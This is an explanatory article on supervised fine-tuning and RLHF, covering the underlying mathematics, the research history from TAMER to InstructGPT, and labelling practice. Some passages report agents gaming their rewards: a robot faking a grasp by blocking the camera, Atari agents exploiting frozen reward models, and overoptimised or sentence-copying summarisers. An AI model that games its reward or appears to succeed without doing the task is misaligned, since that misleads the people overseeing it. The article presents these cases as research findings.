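# Reinforcement learning from human feedback and supervised fine-tuning in the training of AI assistants

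## What are supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback?

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) are two ways of training a language model to behave as an assistant. A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text. Developers first train it on a very large body of writing, mostly from the web. The result, called a base model, continues whatever text a person types in. The training that turns a base model into an assistant is called post-training. In SFT, the model trains on example answers and becomes more likely to produce them. In RLHF, the model writes its own answers, a second model called the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. The reward model has learned to score answers from people's comparisons of one answer with another.

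Most developers who use RLHF run SFT first, so the two methods are usually stages of one process, but people still argue about their relative merits. One common opinion is that SFT has stayed dominant because it is stable, and another is that reinforcement learning produces abilities that imitation cannot. Both opinions depend on assumptions about what each method optimises.

### What a base model does with a question

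Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a textbook known online as the RLHF Book, describes how a base model asked for the capital of France may continue with the same question about Germany and then Italy. In a longer example, Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large Meta model with no post-training, was given the beginning of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. It supplied George W. Bush's name, then continued with the governor of Florida, a fragment of news about an executive order, something like a search query about plant breeders' rights, and a note on which weekday began 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI made by post-training a Llama 3.1 model, answered the same prompt in one sentence and added the dates of Bush's two terms.

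Both models had the fact, but the base model didn't use it to answer. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, attribute this problem to the training objective, because predicting the next word of a web page is a different task from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. On the web, a question about one capital often appears in a quiz, where the most likely next line is another question. The base model's continuation is therefore a good prediction even though it doesn't help the user.

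Pretraining teaches a model to reproduce the mixture of knowledge and skill in its data, so post-training also has to select what should appear in the model's replies. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) points out that a model should recognise a misconception that half the population holds, but should not assert it in half of its replies on the subject. Likewise, a coding assistant should recognise common bugs in order to fix them, but should write code like the best programmers in its training data, who may be rare there.

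### Policies, rollouts and whose answers they are

Language models process and generate text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt $x$, the model assigns a probability to every possible first token of the answer, then to every possible second token given the first, and so on. The probability of a whole answer $y$, written $\pi(y \mid x)$, is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

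The letter $\pi$ stands for "policy", a term from reinforcement learning. A policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to the possible actions in each situation. For an assistant answering a single prompt, the prompt is the situation and the entire answer is the action. A rollout is one complete answer sampled from the policy during training, or one complete sequence of actions if the model is using tools. An assistant's training starts from a model that already writes fluent prose, whereas textbook reinforcement learning usually starts from a policy that acts at random. This difference is important for the mathematics below.

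Training data are on-policy when the current model itself wrote the answers, and off-policy when the answers came from another source, such as a paid writer, another model, or an older version of the same model. Kevin Lu's article *On-Policy Distillation* (2025), written for the AI company Thinking Machines, compares the two to ways of learning chess. On-policy reinforcement learning is like playing games without a coach, while off-policy imitation is like watching a grandmaster, who makes excellent moves but in positions that a beginner will rarely reach.

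### The supervised fine-tuning loss

For SFT, developers collect prompts together with answers worth imitating, called demonstrations. Training then minimises the negative log-probability of each demonstrated answer:

$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\log \pi(y \mid x) = -\sum_t \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $y_t$ is the $t$-th token of the answer and $y_{<t}$ is the tokens before it. Suppose a demonstrated answer has three tokens, to which the model assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.25. The whole answer then has probability 0.1 and the loss is about 2.3. The third token contributes 1.39 of that and the second only 0.22, so training has the strongest effect on the tokens to which the model gave the lowest probability. As the probability of the answer approaches 1, the loss approaches zero.

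Supervised fine-tuning uses the same loss as pretraining but different data. Developers also leave the prompt's tokens out of the loss, so that the model learns to write answers rather than predict users' questions. The RLHF Book calls this prompt masking.

The SFT loss does not distinguish small mistakes from large ones. In *Lecture 7* of a Stanford course on language processing, Yang gives the example sentence "Avatar is a fantasy TV show". Replacing "fantasy" with "adventure" would be slightly off, while replacing it with "musical" would be plain wrong. The loss at that position depends only on the probability the model assigns to "fantasy", so it penalizes both mistakes equally. Yang adds that many requests, such as one for a story about a dog and her pet grasshopper, have no single right answer. A demonstration shows one acceptable story but doesn't show which of its features made it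 acceptable.

### Turning comparisons into a score

People can often tell which of two answers is better even when they would struggle to write a good one. They are less reliable at scoring individual answers. Yang gives the example of a news summary that a human rater might score 4.1, 6.6 or 3.2, with little reason to trust any of these scores, and recommends asking raters for comparisons instead. RLHF therefore needs a way to convert these comparisons into a score for each answer.

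The usual tool is a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each answer a score $r$ and assumes that the chance of a person preferring answer 1 to answer 2 depends only on the difference between the scores:

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}} = \sigma(r_1 - r_2)$$

The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability. If two answers have equal scores, the predicted probability that a labeller will prefer the first is 50%. It rises to 73% if the first answer scores 1 point higher, and to 88% if it scores 2 points higher. Ouyang and colleagues describe this gap in scores as the log odds that a labeller will choose the first answer.

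To build the reward model, developers typically take the model that came out of SFT and replace its final layer, which predicts tokens, with one that outputs a single number for a prompt and answer together. They then train it on the comparisons with the loss

$$L_{\text{RM}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

where $y_w$ is the answer that the labeller preferred and $y_l$ the other. If the reward model scored the winner 1 point higher, the loss is 0.31. If it scored the winner 1 point lower, the loss is 1.31, and training moves the two scores towards the labeller's order.

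This loss depends only on the differences between scores for the same prompt. Adding 5 to all of those scores changes no prediction, so a reward of 3 is meaningful only relative to other scores for that prompt. Ouyang and colleagues set the zero point by shifting the scores so that their labellers' demonstrations had an average score of zero.

Reducing preferences to a single number loses information. RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* notes that preferences drift during labelling, depend on framing, and can form cycles. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no three scores can reproduce all three choices. Labellers also disagree with one another. Ouyang and colleagues' labellers agreed about 73% of the time, and the Bradley–Terry formula treats a split between people with settled, opposite tastes the same as hesitation by people who can barely tell two answers apart. The reward model is therefore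 a fairly rough proxy for human judgement.

### Reward minus a penalty for drifting

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) shows that if the only goal of training is to maximize the average score from the reward model, the optimal policy puts all its probability on the single top-scoring answer, because any probability on a lower-scoring answer reduces the average. This would happen even with a perfect reward model. With an imperfect one, the top-scoring answer may be an abnormal one that scores highly because of an error in the reward model.

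RLHF therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the model as SFT left it:

$$\max_\pi \;\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \beta \, \text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The first term is the average reward of answers sampled from the policy. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's probability distribution over answers has moved from the reference model's. It is the average, over the policy's own answers, of $\log\,[\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)]$. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as the policy favours answers that are unlikely under the reference model. The number $\beta$ sets how heavily this divergence is weighted against reward. According to Rafailov and colleagues, the penalty keeps the policy among the kinds of answers on which the reward model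 is accurate, and it preserves variety.

This objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)} \, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Take each answer's reference probability, multiply by $e^{r/\beta}$, and divide everything by the total $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities again sum to 1. The proof takes two steps, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) sets it out compactly. First rearrange the formula to express the reward as $\beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta \log Z$. Then put that expression into the objective, where the reference model cancels and leaves

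$$\beta \log Z \;-\; \beta \, \text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first part does not depend on the policy. The second is never above zero and reaches zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the unique best policy. (The same rearrangement is the starting point of direct preference optimization, or DPO, which trains on the comparisons without a separate reward model.)

### Three answers, worked through

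Suppose a prompt has just three possible answers, A, B and C. The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the reward model scores them 0, 1 and 2. The reference model is therefore least likely to give C, the answer people like best.

With $\beta = 1$, the multipliers are $e^0 = 1$, $e^1 \approx 2.72$ and $e^2 \approx 7.39$. The products are 0.60, 0.82 and 0.74, which add up to 2.15. Dividing by that total gives 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34.

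| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Reference probability | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| RLHF optimum, β = 5 | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.13 |
| RLHF optimum, β = 1 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.34 |
| RLHF optimum, β = 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.66 |
| RLHF optimum, β = 0.1 | about 0 | about 0 | about 1 |
| SFT on C alone | towards 0 | towards 0 | towards 1 |

At $\beta = 1$, the most likely answer is B, which has the middle reward, because C's initial probability was too low. Always answering C gives a reward of 2 minus a KL penalty of 2.30, for a net score of −0.30. The unchanged model scores 0.5, and the optimum scores 0.77. Under this objective, always giving the highest-reward answer is therefore worse than not training the model, unless $\beta$ is lowered enough.

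In SFT on answer C, by contrast, the loss keeps falling as C's probability rises, all the way to 1. In practice developers stop early, and a network trained on thousands of different prompts will not fit each one perfectly. But the training still pushes in that direction, which lowers B's probability along with A's, even though people rather like B.

SFT does not always narrow a model to one answer. Korbak and colleagues note that the SFT objective amounts to matching the distribution of answers in the training set. If writers supplied A 28 times in a hundred, B 38 times and C 34 times, SFT would train the model toward the same distribution that RLHF reaches at $\beta = 1$. The contrast in the table therefore comes from the data. One demonstration per prompt shows very little of what people want, and demonstrations are expensive.

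The exponential formula also bears on whether reinforcement learning can create abilities, because it multiplies probabilities that already exist. An answer with a reference probability of zero stays at zero whatever its reward. Language models rarely assign exactly zero to anything, but very small probabilities are also hard to raise. At $\beta = 1$, an answer that the reference model would give once in a million attempts needs a reward advantage of about 14 to become as likely as the answer it nearly always gives. On the Bradley–Terry scale, a gap that size means near-unanimous preference. A smaller $\beta$ reduces the required advantage in theory, but the policy still has to sample the answer before any reward can reinforce it. SFT has no such requirement, since a demonstration can show the model an answer that it would never have produced. Thinking Machines draws the same distinction,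 saying that SFT can bring new tokens within the model's range, whereas RLHF-type methods concentrate probability within the existing range.

Korbak and colleagues interpret the closed form as Bayesian inference, with the reference model as the prior belief, the reward as evidence and the optimum as the updated belief. $\beta$ sets the strength of the evidence, and *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes removing the penalty as an infinite update. Korbak and colleagues also argue that reinforcement learning is the wrong frame. They observe that maximising reward without the KL term makes models degenerate, while other methods that minimise a divergence without reinforcement learning work about as well. They therefore attribute the success to minimising the divergence.

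The algebra is sound, but the conclusion is less certain because it describes the end point of training, which real training never reaches exactly. Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ for real answers, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{500}$ possible answers of 100 tokens. Training has to work from samples and stop at some point, and *Conditioning Predictive Models* cautions that an explicit KL penalty often changes little compared with stopping once the policy has drifted a set distance. Korbak and colleagues concede that their account does not yet explain how reward grows with distance during actual RLHF runs. The formula is best taken as a description of the policy that would maximize the objective.

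### Whose answers, and how much feedback

The two methods look most alike in how they update the model's parameters. The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares these updates. SFT moves the parameters in the direction that raises $\log \pi(y \mid x)$ for a demonstrated answer $y$ to a prompt $x$. Reinforcement learning does the same for an answer that the model sampled, but multiplies the update by that answer's reward.

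Jiang and colleagues write SFT as a special case of reinforcement learning. The reward is 1 divided by the answer's current probability for the demonstrated answer, and zero for every other answer. For answer C above, the reward starts at 10 and falls to 2 once C's probability reaches 0.5. This formulation is somewhat artificial, because an ordinary reward does not depend on how probable the answer was, and a model sampling freely would almost never produce a long demonstration word for word.

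The practical differences follow from who writes the answers. In SFT, a person or another model normally writes them, so the training data contain only text that this author would produce. If the trained model makes an error early in a long answer, it must continue from text unlike any in its examples, with no demonstration of how to recover, and it tends to make further errors. On-policy training avoids this gap because the data include the model's own errors. SFT does not require off-policy data, however. Developers can apply the SFT loss to answers that the model itself wrote and a reward model selected, a technique called rejection sampling.

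RLHF is also partly off-policy, because the labellers mostly compared answers the model gave before reinforcement learning. As the policy changes, the reward model has to score answers that are less and less like the ones people judged.

RLHF can learn from bad answers, while SFT can only leave them out of the data. In RLHF, the losing answer in a comparison is used to train the reward model to score such answers lower, and a poor rollout is used to make similar output from the model rarer. The usual reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and GRPO, compare each reward with the level the model normally achieves, then reduce the probability of answers that fall below it. In the worked example, the probability of answer A fell from 0.60 to 0.28 because it scored badly. Under SFT on C, it also falls, but only because probabilities must sum to 1, and the probability of B falls too.

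SFT provides more feedback per answer than RLHF. A 500-token demonstration supplies a target for each token, while a reward model gives the whole answer one score. Thinking Machines describe a model that gets a mathematics question wrong. The reward marks the attempt as a failure but doesn't show whether the model did the operations in the wrong order or made an arithmetic mistake. They estimate that reinforcement learning provides a roughly fixed amount of information per answer, regardless of length, while imitating a teacher model provides an amount that grows with the number of tokens.

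The KL penalty in RLHF can be applied token by token because its logarithm splits into a sum over tokens, and Ouyang and colleagues applied it this way. The model therefore gets feedback at each token on how far it has moved from the reference model, but only one score for the quality of the whole answer.

### Rewards that a program can check

The reward $r$ in the RLHF objective does not have to come from human judgement. For some tasks a program can compute it, by comparing the final number in a solution with the known result or by running code against tests. Training with such a reward is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The RLHF Book treats RLVR as a separate stage of post-training, alongside SFT and training on preferences.

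Suppose that only C of the same three answers passes the check, so the rewards for A, B and C are 0, 0 and 1. With $\beta = 1$, their optimal probabilities are 0.51, 0.26 and 0.23. C's probability has more than doubled, but A is still exactly twice as likely as B, as it was before training, because both failures received the same reward. A reward model trained on comparisons would have scored B above A if B were clearer, politer or nearly right, and might also have done so if B were longer.

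The main tradeoff between a reward model and a checker is between coverage and reliability. A reward model can give graded scores for almost any request, even when no program could define success, but its scores contain errors that a policy can learn to exploit. A checker works only on tasks with checkable results. It is much harder to exploit on those tasks, though tests can miss a bug and a correct number can come from bad reasoning. In *SFT, RL, and On-Policy Distillation Through a Distributional Lens*, the blogger nrehiew gives the checker's lower bias as one reason practitioners often loosen or drop the KL penalty in RLVR. Without the penalty, all policies that produce only passing answers score equally well, however far they are from the reference model.

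Published comparisons of SFT with "RL" often use a checker as the reward, particularly in mathematics or code. These experiments measure how much a model can gain from its own attempts when the reward is reliable. A reward model fitted to people's comparisons of responses is less reliable, so the gain may not carry over to the open-ended requests that make up much of an assistant's work.

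## How did learning from human judgements reach language models?

Reinforcement learning requires a reward, and for many tasks nobody knows how to write one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that scrambles an egg. The reward would have to be a formula over the robot's sensor readings, and a robot can often satisfy a simple formula without doing what its designers wanted. People could demonstrate the task instead, but that is hard when the robot has many joints and a body unlike a human's. Even then, people can watch the robot and judge whether it is doing well. RLHF developed from attempts to train on such judgements, at first in video games and robot simulations.

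### Inverse reinforcement learning and TAMER

In inverse reinforcement learning, a program observes an expert's behaviour and looks for a reward function that would make this behaviour optimal, instead of copying the expert's actions directly. Developers can then train another system on that reward function. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell described this method in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). The method still needs an expert who can perform the task well.

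*Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) introduced TAMER, a framework for training a program without demonstrations. A person watches the program play a game and signals approval or disapproval, in the experiments by pressing one of two keys. The program fits a model that predicts this feedback from the state of the game and the chosen action, then takes the action with the highest predicted approval. It never uses the game's score. It also doesn't add up future rewards, as reinforcement learning normally does, because Knox and Stone assume that the trainer has already considered an action's long-term effects when judging it.

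Nine people trained TAMER programs to play Tetris, and by the third game the programs cleared about 66 lines per game on average. The best automatic methods eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines per game, but only after thousands of games. At least a quarter of the trainers did not know how to program.

TAMER used a simple linear model, and a person had to watch while the program learned. Neural networks that learn Atari games from the screen need hundreds or thousands of hours of play, far more than anyone could supervise this way.

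### Comparing short clips

Christiano's group, from the AI laboratories OpenAI and DeepMind, got round this problem by asking people about less than 1% of what the agent did. (An agent is a program that acts in a game or simulation.) Their system runs three processes at the same time:

1. The agent plays the game or controls the simulated robot. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts its policy to increase the reward that a neural network, the reward predictor, assigns to its behaviour.
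2. The software takes pairs of clips from this behaviour, each 1 to 2 seconds long, and shows them to a person. The person picks the better clip, declares a tie, or says that the two are impossible to compare, in which case the software discards the pair.
3. The reward predictor trains on all the answers so far. It assigns a reward to each moment of a clip and adds these up, and the Bradley–Terry formula converts the difference between two totals into a predicted choice.

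The reward predictor is an early form of the reward model in RLHF. At first the agent moves at random, so a person teaching a backflip might prefer a clip in which the robot happens to tip backwards. The predictor then gives more reward for tipping backwards, the agent does it more often, and later clips contain better attempts to choose between. Christiano and colleagues also assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random, because people sometimes make mistakes even when one clip is obviously better.

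The software trained three predictors on different random samples of the answers and used them to choose which clips to ask about. It drew ten times as many candidate pairs as it needed and kept those on which the predictors disagreed most, on the assumption that answers about those pairs would be the most informative. Choosing pairs at random worked better on some tasks, and Christiano and colleagues call their method a crude approximation.

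Clips were more useful than single frames. Longer clips gave more information per comparison but less per frame, and people needed a moment to understand even a short clip. On the robot tasks, training the predictor on comparisons worked much better than training it on numerical scores, whose scale varied widely. On the Atari games, neither method was consistently better.

### What a few thousand comparisons could teach

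On all eight simulated-robot tasks, agents trained with 700 human comparisons per task nearly matched agents trained on the true reward with ordinary reinforcement learning. The researchers also tested automatic labels, which always favoured the clip with the higher true reward. With 1,400 of these labels, the agents did slightly better than those trained directly on the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the predictor had learned to reward behaviour that usually comes before success, which gives the agent earlier guidance.

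The results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 human comparisons each, were more mixed. In the racing game Enduro, the agent outperformed one trained with a similar algorithm to maximise the game's score. An agent exploring at random rarely overtakes another car, and so rarely scores, but the labellers rewarded any progress towards overtaking. In Q\*bert, the agent never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) also count Breakout as a failure in *Learning through human feedback*, DeepMind's account of the project.

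The researchers then tried behaviours for which no reward existed. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do repeated backflips from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that the team spent two hours writing a backflip reward by hand, and that the resulting flip was much less elegant. Another robot learned to move forward on one leg from 800 comparisons, and an Enduro agent learned to keep level with other cars from about 1,300. These results are closer to the purpose of the method than the Atari and robot scores, but they are weaker evidence because the researchers made the comparisons themselves and could judge the results only by eye.

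Two failures from this project recur in later work. When the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start of training, some Pong agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to endless rallies. Leike and colleagues explain that the agent later reaches situations on which nobody has given feedback, where the reward predictor may overestimate the reward. Continued feedback during training can correct this. In another experiment, a robot that was supposed to grasp an object put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to grasp it. The human judgements were wrong in this case, and more of the same kind would have reinforced the behaviour. According to OpenAI, the team solved the problem by adding thick lines to the image so that evaluators could judge depth.

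### Starting from demonstrations

An agent can learn little from comparisons if it never does anything better than its usual failures. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues therefore trained agents to imitate an expert player first, then continued with reinforcement learning, using a reward model learned from comparisons (*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, 2018). They tested nine games, mostly with comparisons labelled automatically from the game's score. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, which require long exploration before any reward, agents trained on comparisons alone made no progress. Adding demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of play.

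About 1,000 comparisons were enough for the combined method to beat pure imitation in seven of the nine games. It also outplayed the human expert in Pong and Enduro, which even perfect imitation could not have done. In Enduro, the expert was relatively weak and the demonstrations hurt performance. The demonstrations brought the agent to situations it would not have found by itself, and the comparisons let it improve on the demonstrator. Developers of AI assistants later adopted the same order, with demonstrations first and comparisons second.

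Ibarz and colleagues also found that choosing clips by the predictors' disagreement was no better than choosing them at random, so they chose at random. In another experiment, they froze the finished reward model from a successful run and trained a new agent on it from scratch. In three games, the new agent exploited loopholes in the reward model, and its predicted reward rose while its true score collapsed, even though a finished model should have made learning easier. When people continued to label the agent's latest behaviour, they could mark down such tricks as they appeared.

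### From games to text

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, an OpenAI language model. Labellers saw four continuations of a text and picked the best. GPT-2 already wrote readable English, so it only had to learn from these choices what kind of English people wanted. The rest of the training was standard RLHF, with PPO and a KL penalty.

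In two of the tasks, the model continued excerpts from novels in a happy or a vividly descriptive style. After training on 5,000 labelled examples, its continuations were preferred to the original model's 88% of the time for happiness and 86% for description. For happiness, labellers also preferred it 77% of the time to a model whose reward came from an automatic classifier of Amazon reviews. Using 20,000 examples brought no clear improvement. The labellers judged only style, so the KL penalty had to keep the text coherent. Without it, a model trained on the automatic classifier produced strings such as "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily".

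Summarising was harder. The researchers collected 60,000 labels each for posts on the forum site Reddit and for news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. Labellers preferred the resulting summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time for Reddit and 84% for news. These figures were suspiciously high because the models had learned to copy, lifting whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit and 98% for news. Labellers liked the summaries even better when a simple program just copied the first three sentences of each text.

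Copying did improve accuracy. The researchers checked 30 Reddit summaries from each model and found 26 accurate ones from the copying model, against 8 from a model trained by SFT on the human-written summaries. The labelling instructions penalised inaccuracy and did not mention copying. But accuracy doesn't explain why labellers preferred copied sentences to summaries that people had written. Ziegler and colleagues suspect that many labellers checked mainly for copying, because it was a quick way to confirm that a summary was accurate. Agreement on the best of four summaries was also low. The researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time and with the labellers about 40%, where random choice would give 25%.

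The starting model also affected the outcome. When the researchers fine-tuned the model on human-written summaries before reinforcement learning, the final model copied whole sentences only 6% of the time for Reddit and 30% for news. This model was less accurate than the copying model, and labellers liked it less.

One accident showed how much the method depends on its reward. A change to the code reversed the sign of the reward in the happiness task. This alone would usually have produced gibberish, but according to Ziegler and colleagues the bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, so the model was trained towards negative sentiment while its language stayed natural. The instructions told labellers to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, and the reward model had evidently learned to do the same, so the language model soon wrote nothing else, even when the opening was innocent.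 The researchers were asleep and only discovered the problem once training had finished.

### Better labels for summaries

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues returned to Reddit summaries with larger models and more careful labelling. Ziegler's team had collected labels continuously during training, which left little time to detect poor work. Stiennon's team instead sent out comparisons in large batches and retrained the models between batches. They hired about 80 contractors, paid them by the hour so that they gained nothing by rushing, and answered their questions in a shared chat room. The labellers agreed with the researchers on 77% of pairs, about as often as the researchers agreed with one another (73%).

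The dataset contained 123,169 posts, each with a summary by the person who posted it. The researchers kept only posts whose summaries had 24 to 48 tokens, to limit the effect of length. They ran SFT on these summaries, then RLHF on labellers' comparisons, and eventually released 64,832 of the comparisons.

Labellers preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained in this way to the original posters' summaries 61% of the time. The rate was 43% for an SFT model about ten times larger, and about 70% for a 6.7-billion-parameter RLHF model. Part of the 6.7-billion-parameter model's advantage came from length, because labellers tended to prefer longer summaries and the models learned to write up to the limit. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback* puts that model's rate at 65% after correcting for length.

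The comparison with SFT is less impressive than the difference in model size suggests, because the SFT models were imitating summaries that Reddit users had written of their own posts. A model that matched those summaries in style and quality would be preferred to them only about half the time. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test SFT on an equivalent quantity of high-quality demonstrations, which would have cost too much. Their result shows that RLHF can surpass mediocre examples, but not that it beats SFT for the same labelling budget.

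The models also summarised CNN and Daily Mail articles well, although all the summaries and comparisons in their training came from Reddit. The 6.7-billion-parameter RLHF model scored almost as well as a model of the same size fine-tuned on news summaries, while writing about half as many tokens. SFT on Reddit summaries transferred significantly less well. The reward model also transferred to news summaries, where it agreed with labellers 66.5% of the time, nearly as often as labellers agreed with one another (66.9%).

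### Pushing the reward model too far

Stiennon's team also tested how far training could go before the reward model stopped being useful. Using an earlier version of it, they trained a series of policies with weaker and weaker KL penalties and asked labellers to judge the results. Summaries improved at first. With further optimisation, labellers liked them less even though the reward model predicted continued improvement, and eventually its scores were negatively correlated with human preferences. For example, one Reddit user had asked whether 28 was too old to take up gymnastics. An over-trained model's summary of the post began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby" and ended with abuse.

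This resembles what happened to the Atari agents with frozen reward models. Later research measured the effect, known as overoptimization, more systematically. Automatic measures have the same problem. Stiennon and colleagues also selected summaries by ROUGE, a standard score that counts the words and phrases a summary shares with a human-written one. Quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level than with the reward models.

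### Summarising whole books

A labeller can read a Reddit post in a minute, but few projects can pay people to read a novel for each comparison. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) avoided this expense by dividing the task. A fixed procedure cuts a book into passages, and a model summarises each one. The same model then summarises groups of these summaries, and repeats this until one summary covers the whole book. Labellers judge each summary only against the passage or summaries it was made from, so they never need to read the book. Collecting data on entire books would have cost over 50 times as much per example.

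The researchers fine-tuned versions of GPT-3, GPT-2's much larger successor, and tested them on 40 popular books from 2020 that were not in the training data. Two labellers read each book and rated the summaries out of 7. The best 175-billion-parameter model received a 6 for just over 5% of its summaries and a 5 for over 15%, scores that human summaries also sometimes received. On average, its summaries were much worse than human ones, and they often read like lists of events. Dividing the task caused some errors. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the heroine's hand for a dance, and the model, which saw only that passage, reported a marriage proposal. Reinforcement learning on the higher-level summaries gave disappointing results, and the last large model the team trained was noticeably worse than the one before.

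Wu and colleagues also compared RLHF with SFT using the same trained labellers for both demonstrations and comparisons, which the Reddit work had not done. They used a 6-billion-parameter model that summarised single passages. RLHF with 5,000 demonstrations and 5,000 comparisons did about as well as SFT on 10,000 demonstrations. With 10,000 of each, it clearly beat SFT on 20,000 demonstrations. Good demonstrations were therefore about as useful as comparisons at first, but additional ones brought diminishing returns. RLHF's advantage was greater when the researchers counted hours instead of labels, because labellers could make three comparisons in the time it took to write one summary. However, this was a single task, and the researchers measured success by labellers' ratings, which RLHF trains for directly.

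## How did RLHF come to be used to build assistants?

The summarisation models of 2019 to 2021 each did one task, whereas an assistant has to respond to whatever its users type. The first models that could follow a wide range of instructions learned this through SFT alone. OpenAI and Anthropic then applied RLHF to the same problem.

### Instruction tuning on public datasets

Researchers had published many language datasets that pair an input with its correct output, for tasks such as translation or deciding whether a film review is favourable. Each pair can serve as a demonstration once someone phrases the task as a request. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) rephrased more than 60 datasets this way and used them for SFT on a 137-billion-parameter model, a procedure they called instruction tuning. They tested the new model, FLAN, on types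 of task left out of its training. With no worked examples in the prompt, FLAN beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets. On six datasets, FLAN beat GPT-3 by a wide margin even when GPT-3 was given worked examples. The improvement depended on using many datasets, a large model and instructions in natural language.

A month later, Victor Sanh and colleagues published a similar model, T0, in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (2021). They wrote several prompts for each dataset. T0 often outperformed much larger models. The survey *Evolution of Natural Language Processing Technology* (2023) reports that these were up to 16 times its size on standard datasets and up to six times its size on part of BIG-Bench, a large collection of test tasks.

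Both projects focused on the kinds of tasks in their datasets, most of which have answers that a program can mark. Amanda Askell and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic were more interested in open-ended conversation. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), they proposed the general-purpose assistant as a test case for alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. They wanted an assistant to be helpful, honest and harmless. Ouyang and colleagues take these terms to mean that it should help users with their tasks, not make things up or mislead people, and not cause physical, psychological or social harm.

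One of Anthropic's baselines was a prompt made of sample conversations with a well-behaved assistant. The company also used context distillation, which trains a model to answer as though this prompt were present. The distilled model performed about as well as the prompted one.

### Who supplied InstructGPT's data

In January 2021, OpenAI released a beta instruction-following model that it had trained with SFT on demonstrations from its contractors. The contractors had to write most of the first prompts themselves, because people rarely gave GPT-3 direct instructions. Users of the beta model then submitted real requests, which Ouyang's team used to train InstructGPT, the first general assistant trained with the full RLHF process.

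The team hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. Applicants took a screening test in which they flagged sensitive text, ranked answers and wrote replies to delicate prompts. Of the 19 contractors who answered a survey about themselves, about three quarters were under 35, and the most common nationalities were Filipino and Bangladeshi (22% each) and American (17%).

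| Stage | Prompts by labellers | Prompts by customers | What people added |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 11,295 | 1,430 | A demonstrated answer |
| Reward model | 6,623 | 26,584 | A ranking of 4 to 9 answers |
| PPO | 0 | 31,144 | Nothing |

In about 46% of their requests, customers asked the model to generate text, such as a story or an advertisement. Another 12% were open questions, and 11% were requests for ideas. More than 96% of the data was in English. The demonstrations were short. Those for the labellers' own prompts averaged 38 tokens, and half had 18 or fewer.

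### The three stages of training

In the first stage, the team ran SFT on GPT-3 for 16 passes through the demonstrations. After the first pass, the model became worse at predicting demonstrations it had not seen, which is normally a reason to stop training. But further passes improved both the labellers' ratings of its answers and the reward model's scores. The team therefore used the reward model to choose the final SFT model, so even the "SFT only" baseline benefited a little from the rankings.

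In the second stage, labellers ranked between 4 and 9 answers to each prompt. Ranking $K$ answers yields $K(K-1)/2$ comparisons, so each prompt produced between 6 and 36. When the researchers shuffled the comparisons together, the reward model overfitted after a single pass because the same answer appeared in several pairs. Processing all the comparisons for a prompt at once prevented this overfitting and saved computation.

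The reward model had 6 billion parameters, even when it scored answers from a 175-billion-parameter policy. A 175-billion-parameter reward model might have predicted preferences more accurately, but its training could be unstable. The instability was also a concern for a second network, which PPO uses to estimate future reward and which starts as a copy of the reward model. The smaller model also needed much less compute.

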